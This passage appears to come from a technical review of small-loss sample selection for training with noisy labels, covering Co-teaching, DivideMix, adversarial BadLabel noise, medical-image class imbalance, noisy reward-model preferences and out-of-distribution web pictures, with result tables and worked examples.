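*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* describes how workers on Mechanical Turk relabelled the CIFAR training pictures. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and between 17% and 18% of the labels in each of the three sets were wrong. A majority vote cut the errors to 9.0%. A harder set, called "worst", uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which makes 40.2% of its labels wrong. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each picture, and 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

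These errors depend on the picture. The researchers divided each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures and found that the pattern of wrong labels differed between groups far more than chance would explain. Some CIFAR-100 classes also break the condition on the transition matrix that Gui and colleagues' theorems need. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose a particular wrong label for each class more often than the correct one.

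Still, the three workers who labelled each CIFAR-10 picture seldom all gave it the same wrong label. All three agreed on 60.3% of the pictures and were all right on 59.8%, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%. Most pictures that confuse some workers still get the correct label from others, which probably helps a network to learn it.

To compare human errors with artificial ones, the researchers also flipped labels at random with the same transition matrix. Each gap in the table is the accuracy with artificial errors minus the accuracy with human errors, in percentage points.

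| Method | CIFAR-10, "worst" labels | Gap | CIFAR-100, human labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.7% | 9.0 | 55.5% | 1.2 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 2.6 | 57.9% | −0.6 |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 0.3 | 71.1% | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training was nine points less accurate with human errors than with artificial errors, and the networks also memorised the human errors more easily. The accuracy gap was much smaller for the two methods that use the loss to select examples. This suggests that the loss still separates many human errors from correct labels, but the evidence is indirect because both methods do more than select by loss and the table shows only their final accuracy.

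Human labels also make it less clear what counts as an error. Some CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers often chose "man". If a selection method keeps such a picture with the label "man", its precision measured against the official labels falls, although the label describes something in the picture.

### Wrong labels that have the lower loss

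Human errors on CIFAR-10 were fairly mild for selection methods. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied the opposite extreme, wrong labels chosen so that their losses can't be separated from those of correct labels. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed in this way, the network fitted the wrong labels first. After five epochs, they tended to have lower losses than the correct labels, and later the two groups became nearly indistinguishable by loss.

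Most of these wrong labels are on pictures far from the boundary between classes, and they form clusters. A network can therefore learn them as a general pattern, as it does with pair noise. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. Robust DivideMix is a variant Zhang, Song and colleagues designed for this kind of noise.

| Method | Symmetric 40% | Picture-dependent 40% | BadLabel 40% | BadLabel 60% |
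|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8% | 74.1% | 55.7% | 35.7% |
| Co-teaching | 84.7% | 73.0% | 55.5% | 13.0% |
| DivideMix | 94.7% | 82.9% | 57.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.7% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 73.3% |

With 40% BadLabel noise, Co-teaching and DivideMix lost nearly all their advantage over ordinary training. At 60%, they did much worse than ordinary training, which would be expected if they mainly selected wrong labels. Robust DivideMix relies on the finding that a small, deliberately harmful change to the labels raises the loss of wrong labels more than that of correct ones. It uses this difference once, after warm-up, to choose its first labelled set.

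Nobody would produce such labels by accident, so these accuracies don't predict how the rule performs on ordinary data. But with the same share of wrong labels, DivideMix reached 94.7% accuracy in one case and 57.7% in the other, which shows that accuracy can depend heavily on which labels are wrong.

### Frozen features and overlapping losses

Many medical classifiers now use a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, or "frozen". The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and developers train only a small classifier on those features. This saves computation because the pretrained network processes each picture only once. But the small classifier has far fewer adjustable weights than the networks in the CIFAR experiments, so its losses could behave differently.

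Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, tested the rule in this setting on ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They trained a classifier with one hidden layer on the 768 numbers that DINOv2 produced for each photograph. They treated the dataset's own labels as correct and added symmetric or asymmetric noise. The asymmetric noise mixes up similar diagnoses, for instance by labelling melanomas as ordinary moles.

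They then measured how much the loss distributions of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlapped, from 0% (no shared values) to 100% (identical distributions).

| Noise | Average loss, correct label | Average loss, wrong label | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 1.36 | 2.23 | 53.2% |
| Symmetric 40% | 1.58 | 2.12 | 60.7% |
| Asymmetric 40% | 1.23 | 1.62 | 61.0% |

For comparison, under 40% symmetric noise with eight classes, the ideal network in Gui and colleagues' theory would have a loss of 0.51 on correctly labelled examples and 2.86 on mislabelled ones. The measured gap is about a quarter as wide. Li and Wang conclude that the small-loss rule "fundamentally fails" with frozen features.

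The overlap does not establish that, because it measures how well the loss can sort all the examples, while the small-loss rule only needs the examples with the lowest losses to be clean. With an overlap of 61% and equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, no rule based on the loss alone could sort more than about 70% of all the examples correctly, but those with the lowest losses could still be clean.

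Suppose a dataset has 600 correct and 400 wrong labels. The 244 examples with the lowest losses consist of 240 with correct labels and 4 with wrong ones, and among the remaining examples, the losses have the same distribution for both groups. The full loss distributions of the two groups then overlap by 61%, yet 98% of the 244 lowest-loss examples are correctly labelled.

Li and Wang's own measurements of selection precision show a milder version of the same effect. Since 40% of the labels were wrong, choosing examples at random would give a precision of 60%. The table compares this with the precision of choosing the examples with the lowest losses and with that of a method Li and Wang call prediction agreement. This method keeps an example if the classifier's predicted class matches its given label.

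| Noise | Share of examples kept | Random choice | Lowest loss | Prediction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 40% | 38.9% | 60% | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Asymmetric 40% | 40.7% | 60% | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Asymmetric 40% | about 60% | 60% | 68.4% | – |

Under symmetric noise, the rule reduced the share of wrong labels from 40% in the whole set to under 5% among the selected examples, despite an overlap of 60.7%. Under asymmetric noise with almost the same overlap, 18% of the selected labels were wrong, which is still less than half the original share. The overlap is therefore a poor guide to how clean the selected examples are.

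The rule did badly only when it had to select more examples. When it kept 60% of the examples under asymmetric noise, nearly a third of the selected labels were wrong, and precision was only eight points above random choice. If both asymmetric figures come from the same ranking, only about 39% of the examples added between the two cutoffs were correctly labelled, well below the base rate. Among the 40% of examples with the highest losses, about 47% were correctly labelled. Beyond the lowest losses, the ranking was therefore almost no use for finding correct labels.

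This matters in practice because Co-teaching would keep exactly 60% of the examples if it knew the true noise rate. Gui and colleagues select fewer examples than they believe to be clean, which would help here but leave a smaller training set.

When both methods keep the same number of examples, selecting by low loss is more precise than selecting by prediction agreement, under both symmetric and asymmetric noise. Li and Wang argue that agreement is still the more reliable signal, because its precision falls by only 3 points from symmetric to asymmetric noise, compared with 13 for the loss. The stronger argument for agreement is that it doesn't need an estimate of the noise rate to determine how many examples to keep. It kept about 40% of the examples, and these were cleaner than the 60% with the lowest losses.

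They built a training method on this signal. It uses three classifiers in a row, and each learns only from examples whose given label matches the previous classifier's prediction. At 40% asymmetric noise it reached 56.7% balanced accuracy, against 53.6% for ordinary training and 52.1% for DivideMix. Balanced accuracy is the average, across classes, of the share of each class's pictures that the classifier gets right. At 40% symmetric noise, the best method was the one by Liu and colleagues that draws predictions towards earlier ones, with 55.6% against 51.9% for the three classifiers. The new method differs from DivideMix in much more than its selection signal, so these results don't isolate the effect of replacing the loss.

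It is also unclear how much of the overlap comes from freezing the pretrained network. Li and Wang compare their figures with an overlap of 20% to 30% when part of the pretrained network is trainable, but they take that range from earlier work and did not measure it on the skin images. Their other explanation, that similar diagnoses have similar features whatever their labels, would also apply to trainable networks.

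### When a rare class looks mislabelled

The skin images also show that average precision can hide poor results on some classes. ISIC2019 has 12,875 pictures of moles but only 239 of dermatofibromas, a harmless kind of skin growth. At 40% asymmetric noise, Co-teaching classified 68.1% of all test pictures correctly, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls for each class, was only 35.1%, compared with 53.6% for ordinary training.

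| Class | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Moles | 67.4% | 82.5% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 48.6% | 83.9% |
| Actinic keratosis | 54.9% | 13.2% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 52.6% | 0.0% |
| Dermatofibroma | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Vascular lesions | 71.6% | 0.0% |

Co-teaching never recognised three of the eight classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer. This happened because it ranks all the examples in a batch together. A random batch of 128 skin images would contain about one dermatofibroma, and at this noise rate each network would drop the 51 images with the highest losses. A network trained on few dermatofibromas gives them a high loss even when their labels are correct, so it drops them, learns nothing more about the class, and their losses stay high. The second network offers little protection because it has been trained on equally few dermatofibromas and drops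 them too.

Li and Wang also point out that the asymmetric noise changes some rare-class labels, for instance from dermatofibroma to benign keratosis, which makes the rare classes even harder to learn. Their training loss gives extra weight to errors on rare classes. If Co-teaching ranked examples by that weighted loss, the extra weight would have made it more likely to discard rare-class examples.

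Co-teaching collapsed in the same way with two other pretrained networks, where its balanced accuracy was 32.3% and 31.5%. It did not collapse under 40% symmetric noise, where it reached 50.5%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary training. It also did not collapse under 40% asymmetric noise on BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images whose largest class is only about five times the size of its smallest. It reached 94.1% there, compared with 82.3% for ordinary training. Li and Wang conclude that the collapse needs both unequal classes and asymmetric noise. But the blood cells are also much easier to classify, so class sizes alone may not explain the difference between the two datasets.

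Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, looked at the losses of each class directly. They trained all the layers of a 50-layer network, so their results do not depend on frozen features. One of their datasets, DermaMNIST, has about 10,000 skin images in seven classes, most of them in a single class. To imitate human mistakes, they drew the wrong labels from the predictions of a classifier trained on clean images, so that an image would more often get the label of a class it resembles.

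With 20% of the labels wrong, the correctly labelled pictures of the largest class had clearly lower losses than the mislabelled pictures, and Co-teaching kept almost all of the correctly labelled ones. In two smaller classes, the correctly labelled pictures had higher losses than most of the mislabelled ones. Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled pictures in these two classes early in training, and its accuracy on both classes was zero. In most of the remaining classes, it kept the correctly labelled pictures but also many mislabelled ones.

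Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of class sizes more directly, using PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes of similar size. They made an unequal version by removing images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. The table gives overall accuracy, averaged over the last few epochs. The last three datasets already had label errors, so the researchers added none.

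| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 20% | 86.0% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| PathMNIST | 50% | 56.5% | 86.5% | 82.4% |
| PathMNIST, unequal classes | 20% | 82.5% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| PathMNIST, unequal classes | 50% | 55.2% | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| DermaMNIST | 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| DermaMNIST | 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| DRTiD (eye images) | real errors | 46.4% | 38.3% | 41.1% |
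| Kaggle DR+ (eye images) | real errors | 65.6% | 62.4% | 54.0% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | real errors | 37.1% | 35.3% | 21.2% |

On the original PathMNIST with half the labels wrong, Co-teaching selected mostly clean pictures, kept nearly all the clean ones, and beat ordinary training by 30 points. With unequal classes, its lead shrank to 16 points, though some of that drop may come from having fewer pictures to train on. Even at 20% noise, Co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but lower accuracy on the rare classes, so overall accuracy makes the rule look safer for those classes than it is.

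The real errors were harder for both methods. In DRTiD, community health workers graded eye images on a five-step scale of diabetic eye disease, and experts supplied the correct grades. Co-teaching did about as well as ordinary training on the three mildest grades and failed completely on the two most severe. Both Co-teaching and DivideMix ended up worse than ordinary training on all three datasets with real errors. These results are weaker evidence about the loss itself, because they don't compare the losses of correct and wrong labels.

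Ranking examples separately for each class, as Gui and colleagues do, would stop a common class from crowding out a rare one, but it would not improve the ranking within the rare class, which has few examples to learn from. Ma and colleagues made a related change to DivideMix, setting each class's cutoff according to its size. They also replaced the entropy term in the warm-up, which they believe delays confident predictions for rare classes, and added another term to the training loss. Together, the changes raised DivideMix's accuracy on DRTiD from 41.1% to 50.7%, above ordinary training. On the other two datasets with real errors, the modified version beat DivideMix by 9 and 14 points but was still slightly below ordinary training.

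### Human preferences between answers

Developers of language models have recently begun to use loss to filter human preferences. To train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, they show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. If the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13, but if the preference was recorded the wrong way round, the loss is 2.13. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) adapts Co-teaching to such pairs in a method called Collaborative Reward Modeling. Two reward models pick low-loss pairs for each other, and each epoch begins with the pairs that are easiest for the models. With 40% of the training preferences reversed at random, the method agreed with the correct preferences in 74.4% of cases on RewardBench, a separate test set, compared with 64.4% for ordinary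 training and 67.6% for a single model that filtered pairs by its own loss. This suggests that the exchange matters here, as it does in Co-teaching. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses Robust DivideMix as a comparison method on three preference datasets, again with artificially reversed labels. Random reversals are a favourable test, however. Zhang, Jing and colleagues also found that losses varied widely between epochs for pairs that people struggle to rank, and a high loss on such a pair need not mean that anyone made a mistake.

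## Analysis: how the filter treats an out-of-distribution example

In the tests with human errors and rare classes, every picture belonged to one of the listed classes. Web collections also contain pictures that belong to none of them. Such a picture can get a low or a high loss, depending on what it looks like and which label it carries.

### One batch of ten pictures

Suppose a classifier has ten animal classes, including wolf, dog and cat but not coyote. The table shows a batch of ten pictures, with made-up probabilities.

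| Picture | Given label | Kind | Confidence in given label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five clear photographs | correct | clean | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Coyote | wolf | OOD | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Football badge | wolf | OOD | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Wolf in the snow | wolf | difficult clean | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Husky | wolf | closed-set noise | 0.011 | 4.5 |
| Cat | dog | closed-set noise | 0.011 | 4.5 |

Six of the ten labels are correct, so a user of Co-teaching who knew the true noise rate would keep the six pictures with the lowest loss, which are the five clear photographs and the coyote. The network then trains to classify a coyote as a wolf, and the rule discards the wolf in the snow. The rule also rejects the husky and the cat, so it removes all the closed-set noise.

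Keeping a different number of pictures does not solve the problem. If the rule kept five, all their labels would be correct, but only because the coyote happens to have a higher loss than the clear photographs. If the network gave the coyote a probability of 0.95 for "wolf", its loss would be 0.05 and it would rank first. No cutoff could then exclude it without also excluding every correctly labelled picture. To include the wolf in the snow, the rule would have to keep eight pictures, including the coyote and the badge.

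Co-teaching's second network would probably not help, because coyotes look like wolves and both networks would accept the picture.

### The same pictures in DivideMix

DivideMix fits its two Gaussians to the losses of the whole training set, so this example assumes the set has the same mix of pictures as the batch. Dividing each loss by the largest gives scaled losses of 0.02 for the clear photographs, 0.05 for the coyote, 0.51 for the badge, 0.56 for the wolf in the snow, and 1 for the husky and the cat. The two Gaussians from the earlier example, with means of 0.1 and 0.7, give a clean probability w of 0.998 for the coyote and about 0.001 or less for the badge and the wolf in the snow.

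The coyote therefore joins the labelled set as a wolf. Label refinement limits the damage from many mislabelled pictures, but it does not help here because it mixes the given label with a prediction that is also mostly wolf. Even at w = 0.5, the lowest value at which DivideMix keeps a label, the refined label would be 0.9 wolf, and sharpening would raise that to 0.999. If DivideMix put the coyote in the unlabelled set instead, it would discard the label and guess a new one, and sharpening would turn the prediction of 0.8 wolf into 0.993.

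The badge loses its label and gets a guessed one, which again can only be some combination of wrong animals. Real predictions are rarely exactly even, and sharpening enlarges any lead one animal has over the others. A perfectly even prediction would stay even after sharpening, and training on it would probably do little harm. *Jo-SRC* (Yao, Sun and colleagues) trains the pictures it judges to be OOD towards nearly even labels.

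With five classes, a network might predict (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Sharpening turns this into about (0.57, 0.32, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), which widens the lead from 10 points to 25. If the network learned this label exactly and predicted it in the next round, sharpening would raise the top class to 0.75, and a further round would raise it to 0.91. Real networks learn guessed labels only in part, so the top probability would rise more slowly. If the leading class were the given label, its loss would fall from 0.92 to about 0.10, and DivideMix would move the picture into the labelled set.

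Guessed labels also affect the labelled pictures through MixMatch, which blends each picture with a partner. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR settings, the partner has an average weight of about 0.36. For Clothing1M and WebVision, they set the unlabelled loss weight to zero and chose a blending parameter that lowers the partner's average weight to about 0.18. On web data, the badge's false label therefore has limited influence, while the coyote's false label counts as much as a correct one.

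As in the earlier example, a wrong guess replaces the correct label of the wolf in the snow, while the husky and the cat get their true classes.

Sachdeva and colleagues trained DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with pictures from other datasets mixed in. The losses of OOD and mislabelled pictures were practically indistinguishable, so DivideMix treated both as closed-set noise and the network overfitted the OOD pictures.

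### Four failures and their causes

These examples involve four different failures, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place or make them worse.

| Failure | In the batch | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance | The coyote passes as a wolf | The network gives the wrong label a high probability |
| False correction | The badge gets a new animal label | Relabelling can choose only from the listed classes |
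| Loss of difficult clean examples | The wolf in the snow loses its label or drops out | A correct label can have a high loss |
| Misplaced threshold | The method keeps too many or too few pictures | The estimated number of clean pictures is wrong |

Dropping the rejected pictures, as Co-teaching does, prevents false correction but not false acceptance. A stricter cutoff can reduce false acceptance, but it also discards more of the difficult clean examples. In *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead keep each rejected picture's given label and make small changes to the picture until the network predicts that label, because they argue that even an OOD picture has useful features. This avoids choosing a new label from a list that lacks the right one, but it does nothing about pictures the filter has already accepted.

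The threshold depends on what counts as noise. A user who counted only labels that mistake one of the ten animals for another would find two wrong labels in the batch, set the noise rate to 20% and keep eight pictures, including both OOD examples.

DivideMix estimates the noise rate from the losses. Four of the ten pictures have high losses, so the estimate is 40%. This matches the true rate only because two mistakes cancel out, with the coyote counted as clean and the wolf in the snow as noise. If all four wrong labels were on coyotes with a loss of 0.22, nine pictures would have low losses. The estimate would then be 10%, and four of the nine pictures in the labelled set would have wrong labels.

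Methods that keep a fixed share of each batch make another error, because wrong labels are spread unevenly across batches. A single cutoff for all batches avoids that error, but the coyote would still rank ahead of the wolf in the snow.

### A transition matrix with outside classes

The probabilities in the batch were made up, but label-noise theory can predict similar ones if the transition matrix has rows for unlisted classes. In *Extended T*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) add one such row, which treats all unlisted classes as a single "meta class". To estimate it, they sort the pictures into one more cluster than there are classes, assume that the smallest cluster holds the OOD pictures, and take the network's probabilities for a picture near the centre of that cluster. This works best if the OOD pictures look alike and differ from the listed classes, but coyotes would probably end up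 in the wolf cluster.

*Unveiling Open-set Noise* (Feng, Sebe and colleagues, 2025) gives each outside class its own row. If the listed classes are wolf, dog and cat, for example, the outside classes coyote and lynx each get a row. The paper distinguishes an easy mode, in which OOD examples get labels at random, from a hard mode, in which each outside class gets the label of the most similar listed class.

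| True class | Easy: wolf / dog / cat | Hard: wolf / dog / cat |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Dog | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Cat | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| Coyote | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Lynx | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0 / 0 / 1 |

The full matrix also has a column of zeros for each outside class, because nobody labels a training picture "coyote". A single row for all outside classes could not describe the hard mode here. With equal numbers of coyotes and lynxes, that row would be ½ / 0 / ½, which is wrong for both animals. The 2020 method partly makes up for this by estimating a separate matrix for each group of similar pictures.

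Hard noise arises naturally when people have to choose labels from a fixed list. *Instance Correction* gives the example of an annotator who has to label a wolf when the list contains "dog" but not "wolf". The annotator chooses "dog" because the two animals have similar ears, eyes and legs.

Feng and colleagues allow a picture to be ambiguous, with a probability p_i of belonging to each class i. With A listed and B outside classes, the probability that it gets the label j is

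P(given label = j) = p_1 × T_1j + … + p_(A+B) × T_(A+B)j.

Suppose the listed classes are wolf and dog, and a picture has true probabilities of 0.05 for wolf, 0.05 for dog and 0.9 for coyote, which is not a listed class. In the easy mode, the 0.9 is split equally between the listed classes, so the label is "wolf" or "dog" with a probability of 0.5 each. In the hard mode, all of the 0.9 goes to "wolf", so the label is "wolf" with a probability of 0.95 and "dog" with a probability of 0.05.

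After warm-up, a network should come close to these probabilities if it has learned how often each label occurs but has not memorised individual labels. In the easy mode, the loss is 0.69 whichever label the picture has. In the hard mode, the loss for the usual label, "wolf", is about 0.05, lower than that of the clear photographs in the batch. With ten listed classes, the easy mode would give each class a probability of about 0.1, and the loss would be about 2.30, similar to the badge's.

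The same matrix shows where the theorems of Gui and colleagues stop applying. Suppose that 80% of wolves and all coyotes are labelled "wolf". The coyote row then has a 1 in the "wolf" column, which is larger than the wolf row's 0.8, so the condition on columns fails. The ideal network would give the correctly labelled wolves a loss of 0.22 and the coyotes a loss of 0, so the small-loss rule would select the coyotes first. If the network could not tell the two animals apart, it would give them the same probability and therefore the same loss.

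In the easy mode with three listed classes, the coyote entry is only ⅓ and the ideal loss is 1.10. Correctly labelled wolves then have the lower loss if more than a third of all wolves keep their label. The small-loss rule can therefore work for OOD examples with random labels.

### Feng and colleagues' entropy theorem

Several methods look for OOD examples by the entropy of the prediction, on the assumption that a network spreads its probability widely over a picture that fits no class. Feng and colleagues compare the entropy of the same picture under three kinds of labelling. In the clean case, the labels follow the picture's own probabilities for the listed classes, scaled up to add to one. The other two cases are the easy and the hard mode. The theorem assumes that the network has fitted the noisy label probabilities, and states that

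entropy(easy) ≥ entropy(clean),

while the entropy in the hard mode can be higher or lower than in the clean case.

The inequality holds because the easy mode mixes the clean probabilities with a uniform distribution over all the listed classes. This mixing cannot lower the entropy, because the uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy and the entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts.

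For the picture with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), the clean case and the easy mode both give (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. The hard mode gives (0.95, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.20, so the prediction for the OOD picture looks more certain than it would with clean labels.

The hard mode can also have higher entropy than the clean case. Suppose a picture has a probability of 0.09 of being a wolf, 0.01 of being a dog, and 0.45 each of being a coyote or a dingo, and that people label coyotes "wolf" and dingoes "dog". The clean case gives probabilities of 0.9 for wolf and 0.1 for dog, with an entropy of 0.33 nats. The hard mode gives 0.54 for wolf and 0.46 for dog, with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

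The theorem compares three ways of labelling one picture, but a filter has to compare different pictures. A picture of a real wolf with probabilities of 0.95 for wolf and 0.05 for dog would have the same entropy as the hard-labelled coyote, 0.20, and the same loss for the label "wolf", so no cutoff on either quantity could separate the two. In the easy mode, high entropy would still not prove that an example is OOD, because the wolf in the snow could have high entropy too.

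### Why a consistent wrong label leaves nothing to find

A loss-based filter can catch a husky mislabelled "wolf" because the label conflicts with what the network has learned from correctly labelled dogs.

A coyote labelled "wolf" may not conflict with the rest of the training set. No picture is labelled "coyote", and if every coyote is labelled "wolf", nothing teaches the network a different answer. The label agrees with those of similar pictures, so the network can learn it as part of the general pattern for wolves, and learning it early is no sign that the label is correct. Averaging losses over epochs, adding a second network or waiting for a better stage of training won't help, because they all depend on the network's predictions disagreeing with the label at some point. Detecting the coyote would take information from outside these labels, such as a model that has learned what coyotes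 are.

Randomly labelled OOD examples conflict with each other. If some coyotes are labelled "wolf", others "cat" and others "horse", no single label fits them all, and their losses stay high until the network memorises them.

Some false acceptances do more harm than others. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, open-set noise raises the error rate less than the same amount of closed-set noise, but the accepted open-set labels are still wrong.

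### High confidence on unfamiliar pictures

A network may assign most examples of a class it wasn't trained on to one familiar class, or spread them over several. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, trained networks on 80% of the classes in a dataset and had them classify images from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the network classified nearly all the unseen dogs as cats. On MNIST, it usually classified the digit 7 as a 2, but it spread the digit 3 fairly evenly over several other digits. An outside class can therefore behave like the coyote or more like the badge, even within one dataset.

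If someone labelled those dogs "cat", most would probably have a low loss and pass the filter. If the labels were random among the eight known classes, only about one dog in eight would be labelled "cat". The other seven would tend to have high losses, and relabelling would change most of their labels to "cat".

A network can be highly confident about pictures that don't resemble any class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, the scaled input eventually stays in one region.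 From then on, the scores and the gaps between them grow linearly with the factor.

For example, let the scores of three classes be 2α, α and 0, where α is the factor. The softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.67 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 5. By the theorem, the top probability approaches 1 as α grows for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in any region.

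Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how confident a network trained on CIFAR-10 was on several kinds of unfamiliar images. They also trained a version in which half of each batch was noise images, to which the network had to learn to assign equal probability to every class. The table shows the mean confidence in the top class.

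| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained with noise images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

An even prediction over ten classes would give a top confidence of 0.1, but the ordinary network's top confidence averaged at least 0.738 on every kind of unfamiliar image. The mean for CIFAR-100 was 0.764, which is possible only if more than half the images had a top confidence above 0.5. Sachdeva and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both assume that networks are generally uncertain about OOD examples, and these results are evidence against that assumption. It may still hold for some selection methods, because this network had finished training on clean labels and had never seen these images, whereas a filter works on images in a noisy training set.

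These are also the model's confidences in its top predictions, so whether a picture passes the filter still depends on its given label. If the label matches a confident prediction, the rule may accept the picture. If it doesn't, the rule will probably reject the picture, but a method that relabels it will do so with high confidence. Overconfidence can therefore lead the rule to accept out-of-distribution pictures that were labeled by resemblance, and lead relabeling methods to wrongly "correct" those that were labeled at random.

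Training on noise images removed the overconfidence on random noise and much of it on house numbers, but hardly changed it on CIFAR-100 or classroom images. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured more like the training images. A network that has learned to be uncertain about noise may therefore still confidently classify a coyote as a wolf.

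## Surveys of web-collected data

The coyote and the football badge are invented examples. How much such pictures matter in practice depends on how common they are, which researchers have estimated by sampling pictures from the web and checking their labels by hand.

### Counting the wrong labels in WebVision

WebVision has 2.4 million training pictures in the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Li, Wang and colleagues (*WebVision Database*, 2017) collected them by searching for the class names on Google Images and Flickr, and labelled each picture with the class of its query. They then had Mechanical Turk workers judge the labels of 200,000 of the pictures, 200 per class, with three workers per picture. At least two of the three accepted the label for 66% of the pictures, and all three rejected it for about 20%. For "tractor", 199 of the 200 pictures passed, but for "lighter" only 24 did, probably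 because "light" was one of the search terms.

The workers only judged whether each label was correct, so these figures mix closed-set noise with OOD pictures. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*. They suspected that most wrong labels on the web belong to OOD pictures, and checked this on mini-WebVision, a subset used in many papers on label noise. It contains about 66,000 pictures from the first 50 classes of WebVision.

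They drew three random samples of 2,000 pictures. In each sample, they flagged every picture that did not match its label, then went through the flagged pictures again to check whether the true class was one of the 50. If it was, they counted the picture as closed-set noise, and otherwise as OOD. The counts for each sample add up to 1,999.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
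| Correct label | 1,441 | 1,440 | 1,335 | 70.3% |
| OOD | 460 | 429 | 573 | 24.4% |
| Closed-set noise | 98 | 130 | 91 | 5.3% |

About four fifths of the wrong labels (77% to 86%, depending on the sample) were therefore on OOD pictures. Even a method that found every wrong label and always chose the best class on the list could correct only about one in five.

The audit's third sample has 33% wrong labels and the other two 28%. If the checkers had applied the same standard throughout, random sampling would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand times, so they probably treated borderline pictures differently from one sample to the next. Such pictures can change the estimate a lot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an audit of 200 pictures from ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that fool classifiers, in which 60 pictures were unclear. The share of wrong labels is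 7% if all the unclear labels are right and 37% if they are all wrong.

The audit also covers only 50 classes, all fish, birds, amphibians or reptiles. A snake returned by a search for a lizard is OOD in mini-WebVision but closed-set noise in the full WebVision, which has classes for snakes. The OOD share of wrong labels is therefore probably lower in the full set.

### Audits of other collections

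In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) reported an earlier audit of searches for very similar classes. They searched Google for the names of birds, butterflies and moths, aircraft, and dog breeds, and checked 1,000 pictures from each group for what they call cross-domain noise, such as a map of a bird's habitat or a T-shirt with the outline of a dog. Butterflies and moths had the highest share of this noise, at 34.2%.

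These pictures resemble the football badge. The audit does not count pictures like the coyote, because a picture of an unlisted bird species still shows a bird. Krause and colleagues could not measure how many birds had the wrong species name, since they would have needed correct species labels for the search results. Later collections of this kind also lack this measurement. *Webly Supervised Fine-Grained Recognition* (2021) describes both kinds of noise in its web pictures, and *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (2025) calls the noise rates of three such sets unknown.

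Krause and colleagues also tested whether high confidence indicates a correct label on web pictures. They trained a dog-breed classifier on labelled photographs and ran it on 100,000 Flickr pictures in which a detector had found a dog. Even among the pictures it classified most confidently, about 20% of the predictions were wrong. If every picture in this group had been labelled with its predicted breed, the small-loss rule would have accepted them all. The classifier had not trained on the Flickr pictures, however, so the figure may differ for a network that selects examples from its own training set.

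Clothing1M, by contrast, has mostly closed-set noise, which Albert and colleagues attribute to its pictures coming only from clothing sites. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), who built the dataset for *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, corrected the labels of 72,409 pictures by hand and found that 61.5% of the original labels were right. The remaining 38.5% is the top of the range that Song and colleagues cite. The checkers assigned every picture to one of the 14 classes, so this count includes no OOD pictures.

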